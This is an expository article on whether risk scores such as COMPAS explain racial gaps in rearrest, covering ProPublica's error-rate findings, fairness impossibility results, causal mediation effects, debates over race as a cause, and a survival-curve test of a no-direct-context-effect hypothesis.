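# Do risk scores explain group disparities in outcomes? Direct and score-mediated effects of context

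## Risk scores, group gaps and causal diagrams

A risk score summarizes an institution's records about a person as a number or category that predicts a bad outcome. Criminal courts use risk scores to predict new arrests, and lenders use them to predict default. Hospitals and schools also use them. Outcomes after scoring often differ between social groups, and some of that difference can remain among people with the same score.

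ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the method note behind a 2016 news investigation, reports rearrest rates for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those rated low-risk, 35 percent of Black defendants (532 of 1,522) and 29 percent of white defendants (461 of 1,600) were arrested again within two years. The score may have left out something in the defendants' records that would have distinguished higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. Black and white defendants may also have gone home to different housing, job prospects and police patrols, and these conditions may have affected what happened next, whatever the rating. Both explanations could be true, and separating them takes a causal model as well as data.

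The rating in this example comes from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software made by Northpointe. Most people booked into the Broward County jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into several scores. The score used here predicts a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. It runs from 1 to 10, and each step is a decile, a position in a ranked reference population, so a score of 4 does not mean a 40 percent chance of rearrest. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The low category includes 54 percent of the defendants in ProPublica's two-year sample.

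Officials act on these labels. Broward County uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, as quoted by ProPublica, supervision agencies are more interested in people with medium and high scores than in people with low scores.

### The 2016 dispute over COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. It opened with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanors, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and received a score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and received a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for a warehouse burglary. A single pair proves little, because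 there were many errors to choose from. Of the 3,317 people in the two-year sample who received a medium or high score, 1,282 had no new arrest.

ProPublica based its statistical case on error rates. It defined a false positive as a person with a medium or high score who had no new arrest, and a false negative as a person with a low score who had a new arrest. Both kinds of error disadvantaged Black defendants.

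| Share of defendants in ProPublica's two-year sample | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, among all defendants (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, among people with a low score | 35% | 29% |

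Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison, and that a score should be judged by what happens to the people who receive it. This standard is practical because a judge knows the score but doesn't know who will be arrested later. COMPAS did much better on this standard. The online chapter *Algorithmic Fairness* quotes a press account of the company's argument, according to which 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

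Both sides had their numbers roughly right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the numbers could not please everybody. Northpointe's standard is predictive parity: among people above a cutoff, the share who reoffend (the positive predictive value, PPV) is the same in each group. ProPublica's standard is error rate balance, meaning equal false positive rates (FPR) and equal false negative rates (FNR). If *p* is a group's base rate, one equation ties these quantities together:

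FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the score flags a fraction 1 − FNR of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV) / PPV people wrongly. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose that COMPAS had the same PPV in both groups, 61 percent, and the same false negative rate, 37 percent. With base rates of 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, the false positive rates would still be about 42 percent and 26 percent, respectively. As long as the PPV and the false negative rate are equal across the groups, changing the questionnaire or the formula cannot remove that difference unless the base rates converge or the predictions become perfect.

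Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, quantified this impossibility. For a score that matches observed frequencies in the population as a whole, they showed that a weighted sum of the outcome gap at equal scores and the score gap at equal outcomes equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome falls on the groups. That measure is one group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Among the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's sample, Black defendants make up 66 percent of the people with a new arrest and 55 percent of the people without one, so the measure is about 0.12. A reform that leaves the error and this measure unchanged can only move unfairness from one form to the other. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel in the sum.

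The percentages in the table need correcting. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the two-year files contain too many people with new arrests. ProPublica's court records end on April 1, 2016, so people screened after April 1, 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica kept those people if they had a new arrest and dropped them if they did not. The rates of new arrest are therefore too high, and the excess may differ between the two groups. Chouldechova's equation still holds, because it applies to any table of this kind, including one with data errors.

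Neither side's measure explains why the base rates were 51 and 39 percent. Each uses only a defendant's group, score and outcome, not where the person lived or worked after release.

### Sufficiency

Northpointe's comparison has a general form called sufficiency. Write *D* for the group, *M* for the score and *Y* for the outcome. The score satisfies sufficiency if

P(*Y* | *M*, *D*) = P(*Y* | *M*)

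The vertical bar means "among people with". The formula means that once we know a person's score, learning their group does not change the forecast.

Calibration within groups is slightly stricter than sufficiency. It applies to scores that are probabilities, and it requires that in every group, exactly 30 percent of people with a score of, say, 0.3 have the outcome. A score with that property satisfies sufficiency. Any score that satisfies sufficiency can also be made calibrated in every group by replacing each value with the rate of the outcome among people with that value. COMPAS deciles are ranks, so sufficiency is the natural standard for them.

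Authors define these terms differently, which affects how well COMPAS meets them. Chouldechova uses "calibration" for sufficiency as defined above, and her "predictive parity" requires equal outcome rates only among people above the cutoff. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) also requires equal outcome rates below the cutoff. COMPAS comes closer to meeting the narrower standard, because the racial gap in new arrests is about four percentage points among people with medium or high scores and about six among people with low scores. The low scores received far less attention in 2016.

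Some of that six-point gap could be an effect of the categories. As Benger and Ligett stress, a score that is perfectly calibrated in each group can still violate sufficiency once it is divided into "low" and "high". Suppose that, in both groups, 20 percent of people with a score of 1 reoffend and 40 percent of people with a score of 4 do. Among low-rated people in group A, three quarters have a 4 and the rest a 1; in group B, one quarter have a 4 and the rest a 1. The low category's reoffending rate is then 35 percent in group A and 25 percent in group B. The conditions for this exist in Broward County, where ProPublica found that white defendants' scores were bunched toward the low end and Black defendants' scores were spread evenly. A gap within a category is therefore weaker evidence against a score than a gap within a single decile.

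Sufficiency also describes only frequencies. A score may violate it because its designers ignored a useful item in the file, or because something outside the file affects the groups differently after release. Researchers need to write down what causes what to express that distinction.

### A diagram with four variables

Causal modelling goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* names two later works as particularly influential, one by Judea Pearl and one by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. The basic tool is a diagram in which points represent variables and arrows run from direct causes to their effects. The diagram below simplifies one that *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) uses for a survival test on the COMPAS records.

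```
D  <- - ->  U      (associated, direction left open)
D  ------>  M
U  ------>  M
U  ------>  Y
M  ------>  Y
```

*D* is the social group, here race as officials record or perceive it. *U* is context, meaning the conditions around a person, such as housing, work, neighbourhood and policing. *M* is the score or category that officials see. *Y* is the outcome after scoring. All later sections use these letters, except that τ replaces *Y* when the outcome is a time, such as the number of days until a new arrest.

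An **arrow** means that changing the variable at its tail, with everything else in the diagram held fixed, could change the variable at its head. The arrow from *U* to *M* reflects that unstable work or heavy policing can affect the answers and records the software uses to compute the score. The arrow from *D* to *M* covers any influence of perceived race on the score that bypasses context, such as an interviewer interpreting the same ambiguous answer differently for Black and white defendants. The arrow from *M* to *Y* stands for what officials do because of the score, since a score cannot cause an arrest by itself. For example, a judge sets a higher bond, the defendant stays in jail and loses a job, and losing the job affects what happens later.

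A missing arrow is a stronger claim than a drawn one because it rules out an effect. This diagram has no arrow from *D* to *Y*, which encodes the assumption that race does not by itself make anyone reoffend once context and the handling of the case are fixed.

A variable's role depends on its position relative to other variables. *M* is a **mediator** between *D* and *Y* because part of the effect of *D* passes through it. *U* is a **confounder** of *M* and *Y* because it causes both. For example, people in hard circumstances may have higher scores and also more arrests, so scores and arrests would be correlated even if every judge ignored the scores. *M* is also a **collider**, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, here from *D* and *U*.

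When a risk score is a collider, meaning that two variables both affect it, comparing people with similar scores can introduce a bias that is easy to overlook. In a hypothetical population of 400 people, half are in group A and half of each group lives in hardship, so group and hardship are unrelated. An interviewer's prejudice adds one point to the score of everyone in group A, hardship adds one point, and people with fewer than two points get a low rating. The low category then contains 100 members of group A, none of them in hardship, and 200 other people, half of them in hardship, so group predicts hardship within that category. If hardship leads to arrests, group A will look safer than other people with the same rating, only because of how the score sorted people.

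These roles determine which variables a diagram implies are independent. A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point, and conditioning on a variable means comparing only people who share a value of it. Conditioning on a mediator or a common cause **blocks** a path that runs through it. A collider blocks a path unless we condition on it or on one of its effects, which opens the path. If conditioning on a variable leaves every path between two others blocked, it **d-separates** them, and the diagram implies that they are statistically independent among people who share its value.

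Four paths connect *D* with *Y* in the diagram. Their status among people with the same score is as follows, if the dashed link stands for some unrecorded common cause of group and context:

- *D* → *M* → *Y*: blocked, because *M* is a mediator on it.
- *D* ⇠⇢ *U* → *M* → *Y*: blocked, for the same reason.
- *D* ⇠⇢ *U* → *Y*: open, because it does not pass through the score.
- *D* → *M* ← *U* → *Y*: open, because *M* is a collider on it.

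Both open paths end with the arrow from *U* to *Y*. Without that arrow, *M* d-separates *D* from *Y*, so P(*Y* | *M*, *D*) = P(*Y* | *M*), which is the sufficiency condition. The null hypothesis of no direct contextual effect is that this arrow is absent.

Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a score from setting it. ProPublica found that people with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people with low scores. That figure compares people by the scores they received, and it does not show what would happen if a clerk changed a person's score from 8 to 3 and left their circumstances as they were. P(*Y* | *M* = low) is the distribution of outcomes among people who have a low score, while P(*Y* | do(*M* = low)) is the distribution that would result if somebody gave everyone a low score. In the diagram, the do-operation erases all arrows into *M* and leaves the rest in place.

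The same distinction applies to groups. P(*Y* | *D* = *d*) is the rate in the records, and it reflects every difference in context that goes along with group membership. P(*Y* | do(*D* = *d*)) is the rate in a hypothetical population where setting *D* has cut its link with *U*. In this diagram, any remaining difference between groups must then pass through the score. Setting a person's race is an odd idea, and many scholars object to it. Han and colleagues respond by treating perceived race as the cause. An experimenter can at least vary perception, for instance by changing the race printed on a case file.

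## How causal models divide a group gap into paths

In the four-variable diagram, context can affect rearrest directly, from *U* to *Y*, or through the score. The arrows do not show the size of either effect. To measure them, researchers imagine changing a person's context while the score stays fixed, and they can define "fixed" in more than one way.

### Controlled and natural effects

The context *U* is 1 if a person lives in a disadvantaged area and 0 otherwise. *Y*(*u*, *m*) is the outcome a person would have with context *u* and score *m*, and *M*(*u*) is the score the person would receive in context *u*. E[ ] is the population average, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as rearrest is the share of people who have it.

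The **controlled direct effect** sets everybody's score to the same value *m* and changes only the area:

CDE(*m*) = E[*Y*(1, *m*)] − E[*Y*(0, *m*)]

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces this contrast to a 1986 paper by Robins. The contrast suits a planner who wants to know how much living in a disadvantaged area would still add to the rearrest rate if judges treated every defendant as low-risk.

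The **natural direct effect** lets scores differ from person to person. Each person keeps the score they would have received living elsewhere, and only the area changes:

NDE = E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))]

The **natural indirect effect** does the reverse. Everybody lives elsewhere, but each person's score changes to the one they would have received in a disadvantaged area:

NIE = E[*Y*(0, *M*(1))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))]

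These two formulas follow Pearl (2013), *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which dates from 2001. Pearl's medical example shows how much controlled and natural direct effects can differ. A patient takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has a controlled direct effect when aspirin is fixed at a normal dose, but its natural direct effect is zero, because aspirin is then held at the amount the patient would take without the drug, which is none. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding variables constant cannot disable the direct path.

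The natural effects suit a reform that stops scoring software from responding to where a person lives but lets scores vary for other reasons. But the formulas require the outcome a person would have if they lived in a disadvantaged area with the score they would have received elsewhere. Nobody can observe that combination directly, even in a randomized experiment with two groups. Pearl shows that researchers can still calculate the average outcome under certain assumptions, chiefly that no unmeasured factor affects both score and outcome. The natural direct effect is then an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each score is outside disadvantaged areas.

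### A worked example

Suppose 60 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B live in disadvantaged areas, and the groups are otherwise alike. Living in such an area directly raises the chance of rearrest by 10 percentage points, perhaps because jobs are scarce and patrols are frequent. It also raises the chance of a high risk score by 30 percentage points. A high score raises the chance of rearrest by 5 percentage points, through detention and the job losses that follow.

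For each resident, the area adds 10 points directly and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points through the score. The share of people living in these areas is 40 percentage points higher in group A than in the other group, so the gap between the groups is 0.4 × (10 + 1.5) = 4.6 points. Of this, 4.0 points are a direct effect of context and 0.6 points are score-mediated. If judges stopped acting on the scores, about 87 percent of the gap would remain.

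The arithmetic is simple here because the area adds 10 points regardless of a person's score. The controlled and natural direct effects are therefore equal, and the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect.

Now suppose a lost job is harder to replace in a disadvantaged area, so that a high score raises rearrest by 15 points there and by 5 points elsewhere. Let the chance of a high score be 50 percent in disadvantaged areas and 20 percent elsewhere. The controlled direct effect is now 10 points at a low score and 20 at a high one. The natural direct effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 points, and the natural indirect effect is still 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. But the total effect of the area is 16.5 points, 3 more than the sum of the two natural effects. The extra 3 points arise because the area gives more people a high score and also makes a high score more harmful.

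Pearl's accounting includes these points by measuring the indirect effect in the other direction. If residents of disadvantaged areas received the scores they would have had elsewhere, their rearrest rate would fall by 4.5 points, and 12 + 4.5 = 16.5. The score-mediated part is 1.5 or 4.5 points, depending on the starting point, so a claim that some percentage of a gap "is due to the score" is incomplete unless the starting point is given.

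### The standard fairness model

These formulas divide an effect of context, but disputes such as the one over COMPAS start from an observed gap between groups, part of which may not be an effect of group membership. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, offer a template for such cases called the standard fairness model. It sorts variables into a protected attribute (here *D*), confounders *Z* that are associated with the attribute but not caused by it, mediators *W* that the attribute may affect, and an outcome *Y*.

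```
D  <- - ->  Z
D  ------>  W
D  ------>  Y
Z  ------>  W
Z  ------>  Y
W  ------>  Y
```

In the COMPAS illustration, the outcome is the software's own prediction. Age and sex are confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge are mediators. Non-white defendants were 9 percentage points more likely to be classified as high-risk. The model divides that difference into a part that comes from race's association with age and sex, a part that comes from criminal records, and a part that comes directly from race.

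For two groups coded 0 and 1, the split is:

P(*Y* | *D* = 1) − P(*Y* | *D* = 0) = NDE − NIE\* + (*S*₀ − *S*₁)

- NDE = P(*Y*(1, *W*(0))) − P(*Y*(0))
- NIE\* = P(*Y*(1, *W*(0))) − P(*Y*(1))
- *S*ᵈ = P(*Y*(*d*)) − P(*Y* | *D* = *d*), for *d* = 0 or 1

*Y*(*d*) is the outcome a person would have as a member of group *d*, with the mediators taking the values they would have in that group. The direct part changes the group while keeping the mediators at their group 0 values. The indirect part holds the group at 1 and changes the mediators from their group 1 values to their group 0 values. It has a minus sign because this change is in the reverse direction, like the 4.5-point effect above. The spurious terms compare the outcome if everybody belonged to group *d* with the outcome among its actual members. These can differ because of confounders such as age, which would not change if people were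 reassigned to a group.

We cannot tell from the size of a group gap alone which paths produced it. Plečko and Bareinboim show this with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the admission rate was 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. In one model, science departments admit 80 percent of applicants and arts departments admit 10 percent, regardless of gender, but 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women apply to the sciences. The gap is 0.2 × 70 = 14 points, and all of it is indirect because it comes from the choice of department. In a second model, the department makes no difference, and the university directly gives men a 14-point advantage. Both models produce the same gap, and we can distinguish them only with figures by department.

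A direct effect can also average out to zero. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company favours men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. If the two age groups are equally large, the natural direct effect of gender is zero, although gender affects hiring at every age. A zero average therefore doesn't show that the causal diagram has no arrow from gender to hiring. Plečko and Bareinboim address this by calculating effects within narrower groups.

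### One route under several names

The names of the parts depend on where an analyst places each variable. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code among their examples of confounders. In a model that treats it as one, an effect of neighbourhood on rearrest belongs to the spurious part of a racial gap. The neighbourhood may really cause the arrests, and "spurious" means only that the model does not count its influence as an effect of race.

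Another analyst may hold that race shapes where people live, for instance through housing discrimination. That analyst draws an arrow from race to neighbourhood and counts the same arrests as an indirect effect of race. Han and colleagues leave the link between race and context open and study the effects of context. They count the neighbourhood's own influence on rearrest as a direct effect of context.

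An analyst can also leave the variable out of the diagram, as the philosopher Lily Hu notes in Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020). In her example, a labour market steers Black and white workers into different jobs. Two analysts may agree that this steering lowers Black workers' wages, but if only one draws it as a separate point, the other's "direct effect of race" on wages includes it. The direct effect of race can therefore shrink as analysts add points to a diagram, even when they agree about the facts.

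The table applies these choices to the simple version of the worked example, where the effects add up. The last row also uses the chances of a high score given above, 50 percent in disadvantaged areas and 20 percent elsewhere.

| Place of neighbourhood in the diagram | Names for the parts of the 4.6-point gap |
|---|---|
| Confounder: associated with race, not caused by it | Spurious: 4.6 |
| Mediator: race affects where people live | Indirect effect of race: 4.6 |
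| The cause under study | Direct effect of context: 4.0; score-mediated effect: 0.6 |
| Left out, with the score as the only mediator | "Direct effect of race": about 3.6; credited to the score: about 1.0 |

Researchers often make such choices without defending them. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* (Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 836 empirical studies published in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* from 2013 to 2016. In 62 percent of them, researchers adjusted for race, socioeconomic position or both, but they gave an explicit reason in only a third of those. According to the review, the unspoken assumption is that these variables are confounders.

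### Two meanings of "through the score"

The last row of the table lists 1.0 point as passing through the score, but only 0.6 points of that pass through detention. The other 0.4 points pass "through the score" in a second sense.

In the causal meaning, called mediation, the score changes what officials do, and their decisions change what happens to the defendant. In the statistical meaning, the score summarizes causes that would affect the outcome even without it. The score captures these causes as a barometer reading captures the air pressure that brings rain.

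In the example, 79 percent of high-scoring people in group A and 38 percent in group B live in disadvantaged areas. The area's direct effect therefore leaves a gap of about 4 points between the groups at high scores and about 3.5 points at low scores. Weighted by how common each score is in group B, the average gap at equal scores is about 3.6 points. This is smaller than the 4.0-point direct effect because members of the two groups with the same score are somewhat more alike in where they live.

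Suppose the county still calculates the scores but no longer shows them to judges. The score-mediated effect disappears and the total gap falls to 4.0 points. The gap at equal scores is still about 3.6 points, so an analyst who subtracts it from the total gap would attribute about 0.4 points to the score, even though the score affects no one.

A more informative score can account for more of the gap statistically even if detention transmits no more of it. Suppose the vendor adds a decimal to each score that records the defendant's area, and judges ignore the decimal. The gap between the groups then vanishes among people with identical scores. The score now captures the whole effect of the area, but the area still does just as much harm, and detention still transmits only 0.6 points of the gap. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, prove the statistical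 part of this point more generally, showing that a score equal to the true probability of the outcome, given group, confounders and mediators, leaves no gap at equal scores.

Han and colleagues describe *M* in both senses. They use the COMPAS category as "a proxy for the algorithm-based criminal justice system decisions", which is the causal meaning, but also write that the score summarizes a defendant's age, criminal history and other background information, which is the statistical one. A claim that the score "accounts for" a racial gap could therefore mean that judges' use of scores produces the gap, or only that the scores are correlated with whatever produces it. Changing how judges use the scores would narrow the gap only in the first case.

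### Whether race can be a cause

Talking about a "direct effect of race" assumes that race can have effects. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that causes must be "things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments" (recounted in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*). Experimenters cannot assign a person a race, so by this standard race is not a cause. Pearl and others consider the standard too strict. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) cites Pearl's example of the moon, which causes the tides although nobody can move it.

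Two proposals keep Holland's requirement but redefine the treatment. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, replace the trait with other people's perception of it, as Han and colleagues later did. This gives the treatment a starting time, so researchers can tell which variables came before it. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can vary one at a time.

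Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the counterfactual model itself, in which researchers imagine people who are identical except for race and measure the "treatment effect" of changing that one feature. She argues that this misunderstands race, because social meanings and practices are part of what race is. She adds that "discrimination" both describes and condemns an action, so evidence of a causal relation cannot establish discrimination without a moral theory of fair treatment.

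Hu's essay criticizes the decompositions for assuming modularity, meaning that one arrow keeps working in the same way when an analyst cuts another. She asks why race should affect police killings in the same way in a world where Black and white people were equally wealthy. The worked example similarly assumes that a disadvantaged area would still add 10 points if the two groups lived there in equal proportions, but patrols and employers might then treat the area differently. The objection is stronger against such large changes to society than against small changes, such as removing a single question from the COMPAS questionnaire.

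Perceived race has the same problem, according to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. They cite studies in which stereotypically Black names led people to form beliefs about income and criminal record, and psychological research in which observers were more likely to see a shove as violent when a Black person did it. If seeing someone as Black includes such beliefs, researchers who hold them fixed remove part of the treatment they want to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state what they take race to be and which differences they think should not matter, but do not reject empirical tests of discrimination.

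Other philosophers and social scientists accept much of this criticism but try to keep causal models. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) compare race with a colour. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one because it is red, even though nobody can stop the thing being red without also stopping it being crimson. They argue that race can likewise have effects even though nobody can change it without changing the social facts that constitute it. The analyst must still say which of those facts should change and defend the choice.

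Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that holding everything else equal is only one way to define an effect of race. A study of prosecutors could compare a Black and a white arrestee who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. It could also compare a Black arrestee from Brownsville with a white arrestee from the rich and largely white Upper East Side. Both comparisons measure well-defined effects on a prosecutor's decision, but the choice of comparison can determine the finding. In Leavitt's reanalysis of a campaign experiment, Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates when traits associated with ethnicity could vary with it, but showed no detectable preference when those traits were equal. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* argues, more cautiously, that it is reasonable to withhold judgment on whether race is a cause.

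The dispute is less of a problem for research on context than for research on race. Perceived race fits the arrow from *D* to *M* better than it fits segregated housing, because the housing existed long before any court official saw the defendant. Researchers can also explain a gap between groups without modeling race as a treatment. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* reports that in 2014 VanderWeele and Robinson proposed asking about interventions on things people can change, such as education or socioeconomic status.

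Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, give an exact formula of this kind. Take living in a disadvantaged area as the treatment *U*, and let δ be its effect on an individual's outcome and *Y*⁰ the outcome that person would have living elsewhere. With subscripts for averages within groups A and B, the gap is the sum of four parts:

- **Baseline:** E_A(*Y*⁰) − E_B(*Y*⁰), the gap that would remain if nobody lived in such an area.
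- **Prevalence:** E_B(δ) × [E_A(*U*) − E_B(*U*)], the part due to more members of one group living there.
- **Effect:** E_A(*U*) × [E_A(δ) − E_B(δ)], the part due to the area affecting one group more on average.
- **Selection:** Cov_A(*U*, δ) − Cov_B(*U*, δ), the part due to differences in who lives there within each group.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the people who live in disadvantaged areas are the ones those areas affect most. The selection part could matter if, for example, the most vulnerable families in group B could afford to move away but those in group A could not. In the worked example, prevalence accounts for the whole gap of 4.6 points (11.5 × 0.4), and the other three parts are zero.

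The formula uses race only to decide which people go into which average, without changing anyone's race, so it cannot show whether race caused the difference in where people live. It does treat the area as a cause. To estimate the area's effect, researchers must rule out the possibility that people who were already more likely to face arrest were also more likely to live there.

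## What the null hypothesis of no direct contextual effect says

Researchers need to know who lives in a disadvantaged area to estimate how much living there adds to rearrest. The COMPAS records have no data on defendants' economic circumstances or the support available to them. Han and colleagues therefore ask a narrower question, whether the direct effect of context could be exactly zero, which they can test using only race, risk category and dates. They work out what the records would look like if the effect were zero, then compare that with the actual records.

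### The full diagram

After release, a person may be arrested for a new offence or returned to custody for something that is not a crime, such as missing a probation meeting. Han and colleagues write τ for the time from release to a new arrest and τ′ for the time to a non-criminal return. The records contain only the earlier of the two times, *T*, because the first event prevents the other from being observed.

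```
D  <- - ->  U      (associated, direction left open)
D  ------>  M
U  ------>  M
U  ------>  τ
U  ------>  τ′
M  ------>  τ
M  ------>  τ′
τ  ------>  T
τ′ ------>  T
```

The letters have the same meanings as in the simpler diagram, and the researchers do not observe *U*. Here too, race has no direct arrow into the outcome, whether τ or τ′.

The null hypothesis of no direct contextual effect, H0, is that context does not directly affect τ or τ′. Accepting it means deleting the arrows from *U* to τ and τ′. The comparison of rearrest times relies only on deleting the arrow into τ.

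H0 leaves the arrow from *U* to *M* in place, so it allows poverty or heavy policing to raise people's scores. It also allows large gaps in outcomes between groups. Suppose 30 percent of people with a low rating and 60 percent of everyone else are arrested again, whatever their race. If 40 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B have a low rating, the overall rearrest rates are 48 and 39 percent. That 9-point gap is consistent with H0 because it comes entirely from the difference in ratings.

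### Interventional racial parity and Theorem 3.2

For each category, P(τ > *t* | *M* = *m*) is the share of people who have had no new arrest by time *t*. Plotted against *t*, it is a survival curve, which starts at 100 percent and falls as arrests accumulate. Han and colleagues define **interventional racial parity** as the condition that, for every time *t* and every category *m*,

P(τ > *t* | do(*D* = Black), *M* = *m*) = P(τ > *t* | do(*D* = white), *M* = *m*)

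An earlier version of the paper, which called the hypothesis "counterfactual racial parity", explains it with two people who are identical except for their perceived race. The formula instead compares the people who would get a low rating if officials saw everybody as Black with those who would get one if officials saw everybody as white. If interviewers add a point to the score of anyone they see as Black, the two groups differ, and the first may stay free of arrest longer for the reason given in the earlier collider example. Parity can then fail even though race doesn't change anyone's conduct after release.

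Under H0 this complication disappears. Theorem 3.2 is that, if H0 and the rest of the diagram hold,

P(τ > *t* | do(*D* = *d*), *M* = *m*) = P(τ > *t* | *D* = *d*, *M* = *m*) = P(τ > *t* | *M* = *m*)

The left-hand side describes an experiment on race that nobody can run. The middle expression is a survival curve that anyone can estimate from court records, and the right-hand side does not mention race. The proof has five steps:

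1. Delete the arrows from *U* to τ and τ′. As in the simpler diagram, *M* then d-separates *D* from τ.
2. Split the left-hand side by context. It equals the sum, over every possible context *u*, of P(τ > *t*, *U* = *u* | do(*D* = *d*), *M* = *m*). Nobody needs to know the contexts, because the next steps add them up again.
3. Add the condition *D* = *d* to each term. This changes nothing, since everybody has *D* = *d* after the intervention.
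4. Replace the probabilities under intervention with observed ones and add up the terms. The result is P(τ > *t* | *D* = *d*, *M* = *m*).
5. Drop *D*, which step 1 allows. The result is P(τ > *t* | *M* = *m*).

The theorem is correct, but step 4 also depends on H0, and the earlier version of the paper justifies it only by the fact used in step 3. Setting everybody's race can cut the link between race and neighbourhood, which may change the share of low-rated people who live in a given context, and individual terms may change with it. The total stays the same only because, under H0, people in the same category have the same survival curve in every context.

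Interventional racial parity follows at once as Corollary 3.3, since the final expression is the same for both races.

By the theorem, if H0 and the diagram are correct, the survival curves of Black and white defendants in the same category must coincide. If the curves differ, either H0 or some other part of the diagram is wrong, and Han and colleagues conclude that it is H0. They test each category separately, writing H0(*m*) for the hypothesis that the two curves in category *m* are equal at all times. A difference in one category is enough to reject H0, and in the COMPAS records that category is the low one.

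Rejecting H0 does not show that interventional racial parity fails. In the earlier worked example, where the score responds to area in the same way for everyone, the groups differ by about 3.5 to 4 points at equal scores. But if race is only associated with area and does not cause it, changing everyone's race would change neither their areas nor their scores, and parity would hold exactly. The theorem therefore does not support the suggestion in the earlier version of the paper that parity breaks down over longer follow-up because the curves separate.

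### H0 taken literally

Once the arrows from *U* are gone, the only arrow into τ comes from *M*, so only *M* and chance can make one person's arrest come sooner than another's. Among people with the same rating, a 19-year-old and a 60-year-old would have the same survival curve, and so would a person with no record and a person with ten convictions.

Under H0, *M* is the only cause of τ in the diagram, so nothing confounds the two, and the survival curve of people with a low rating is also the curve that would result from giving everybody a low rating. In ProPublica's two-year sample, about a third of people with a low score and about six in ten of the others had a new arrest. Read literally, H0 implies that officials' responses to the ratings produce that entire difference, and that changing a high-risk defendant's rating to low would nearly halve their chance of rearrest. Detention may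 well cause some new offences, but it is hard to believe that it causes enough to explain the whole difference.

Han and colleagues avoid this conclusion by assuming that the category is a "fully informative (but likely biased)" summary of age, sex, criminal history and other background. Age may then affect rearrest, as long as knowing someone's age doesn't help predict rearrest once we know their category. This is what "through the score" means statistically, and it makes H0 more plausible. The assumption is strong for a score with only three categories, and we can check it.

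The assumption fails for sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) plots reoffending against COMPAS scores in Broward County. Fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and the difference was about two points across the scale. At that score, the difference by race is only about one point, even though the score plainly leaves out something that predicts rearrest.

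The Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use, shows a similar result for age. In a 2017 article summarized by Palo Alto University, Monahan, Skeem and Lowenkamp studied 7,350 federal offenders. Within every risk category, older people had lower arrest rates than younger people, even though the instrument already adds up to 2 of its 18 points for youth. A score can therefore include a variable and still give it the wrong weight.

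Criminal records also vary widely within a category. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) lists people with significant criminal histories but low COMPAS scores for violence. These cases make it doubtful that the category fully captures criminal history, though they don't show how much that history matters for later arrests.

This leaves a choice about where age, sex and criminal history belong. If they count as context, H0 is false before anyone compares Black and white defendants, and rejecting it tells us nothing new. If they do not count as context, the diagram omits them. They then need a variable of their own, *X*, with arrows to *M* and τ and a link to *D*:

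```
D  <- - ->  X
X  ------>  M
X  ------>  τ
```

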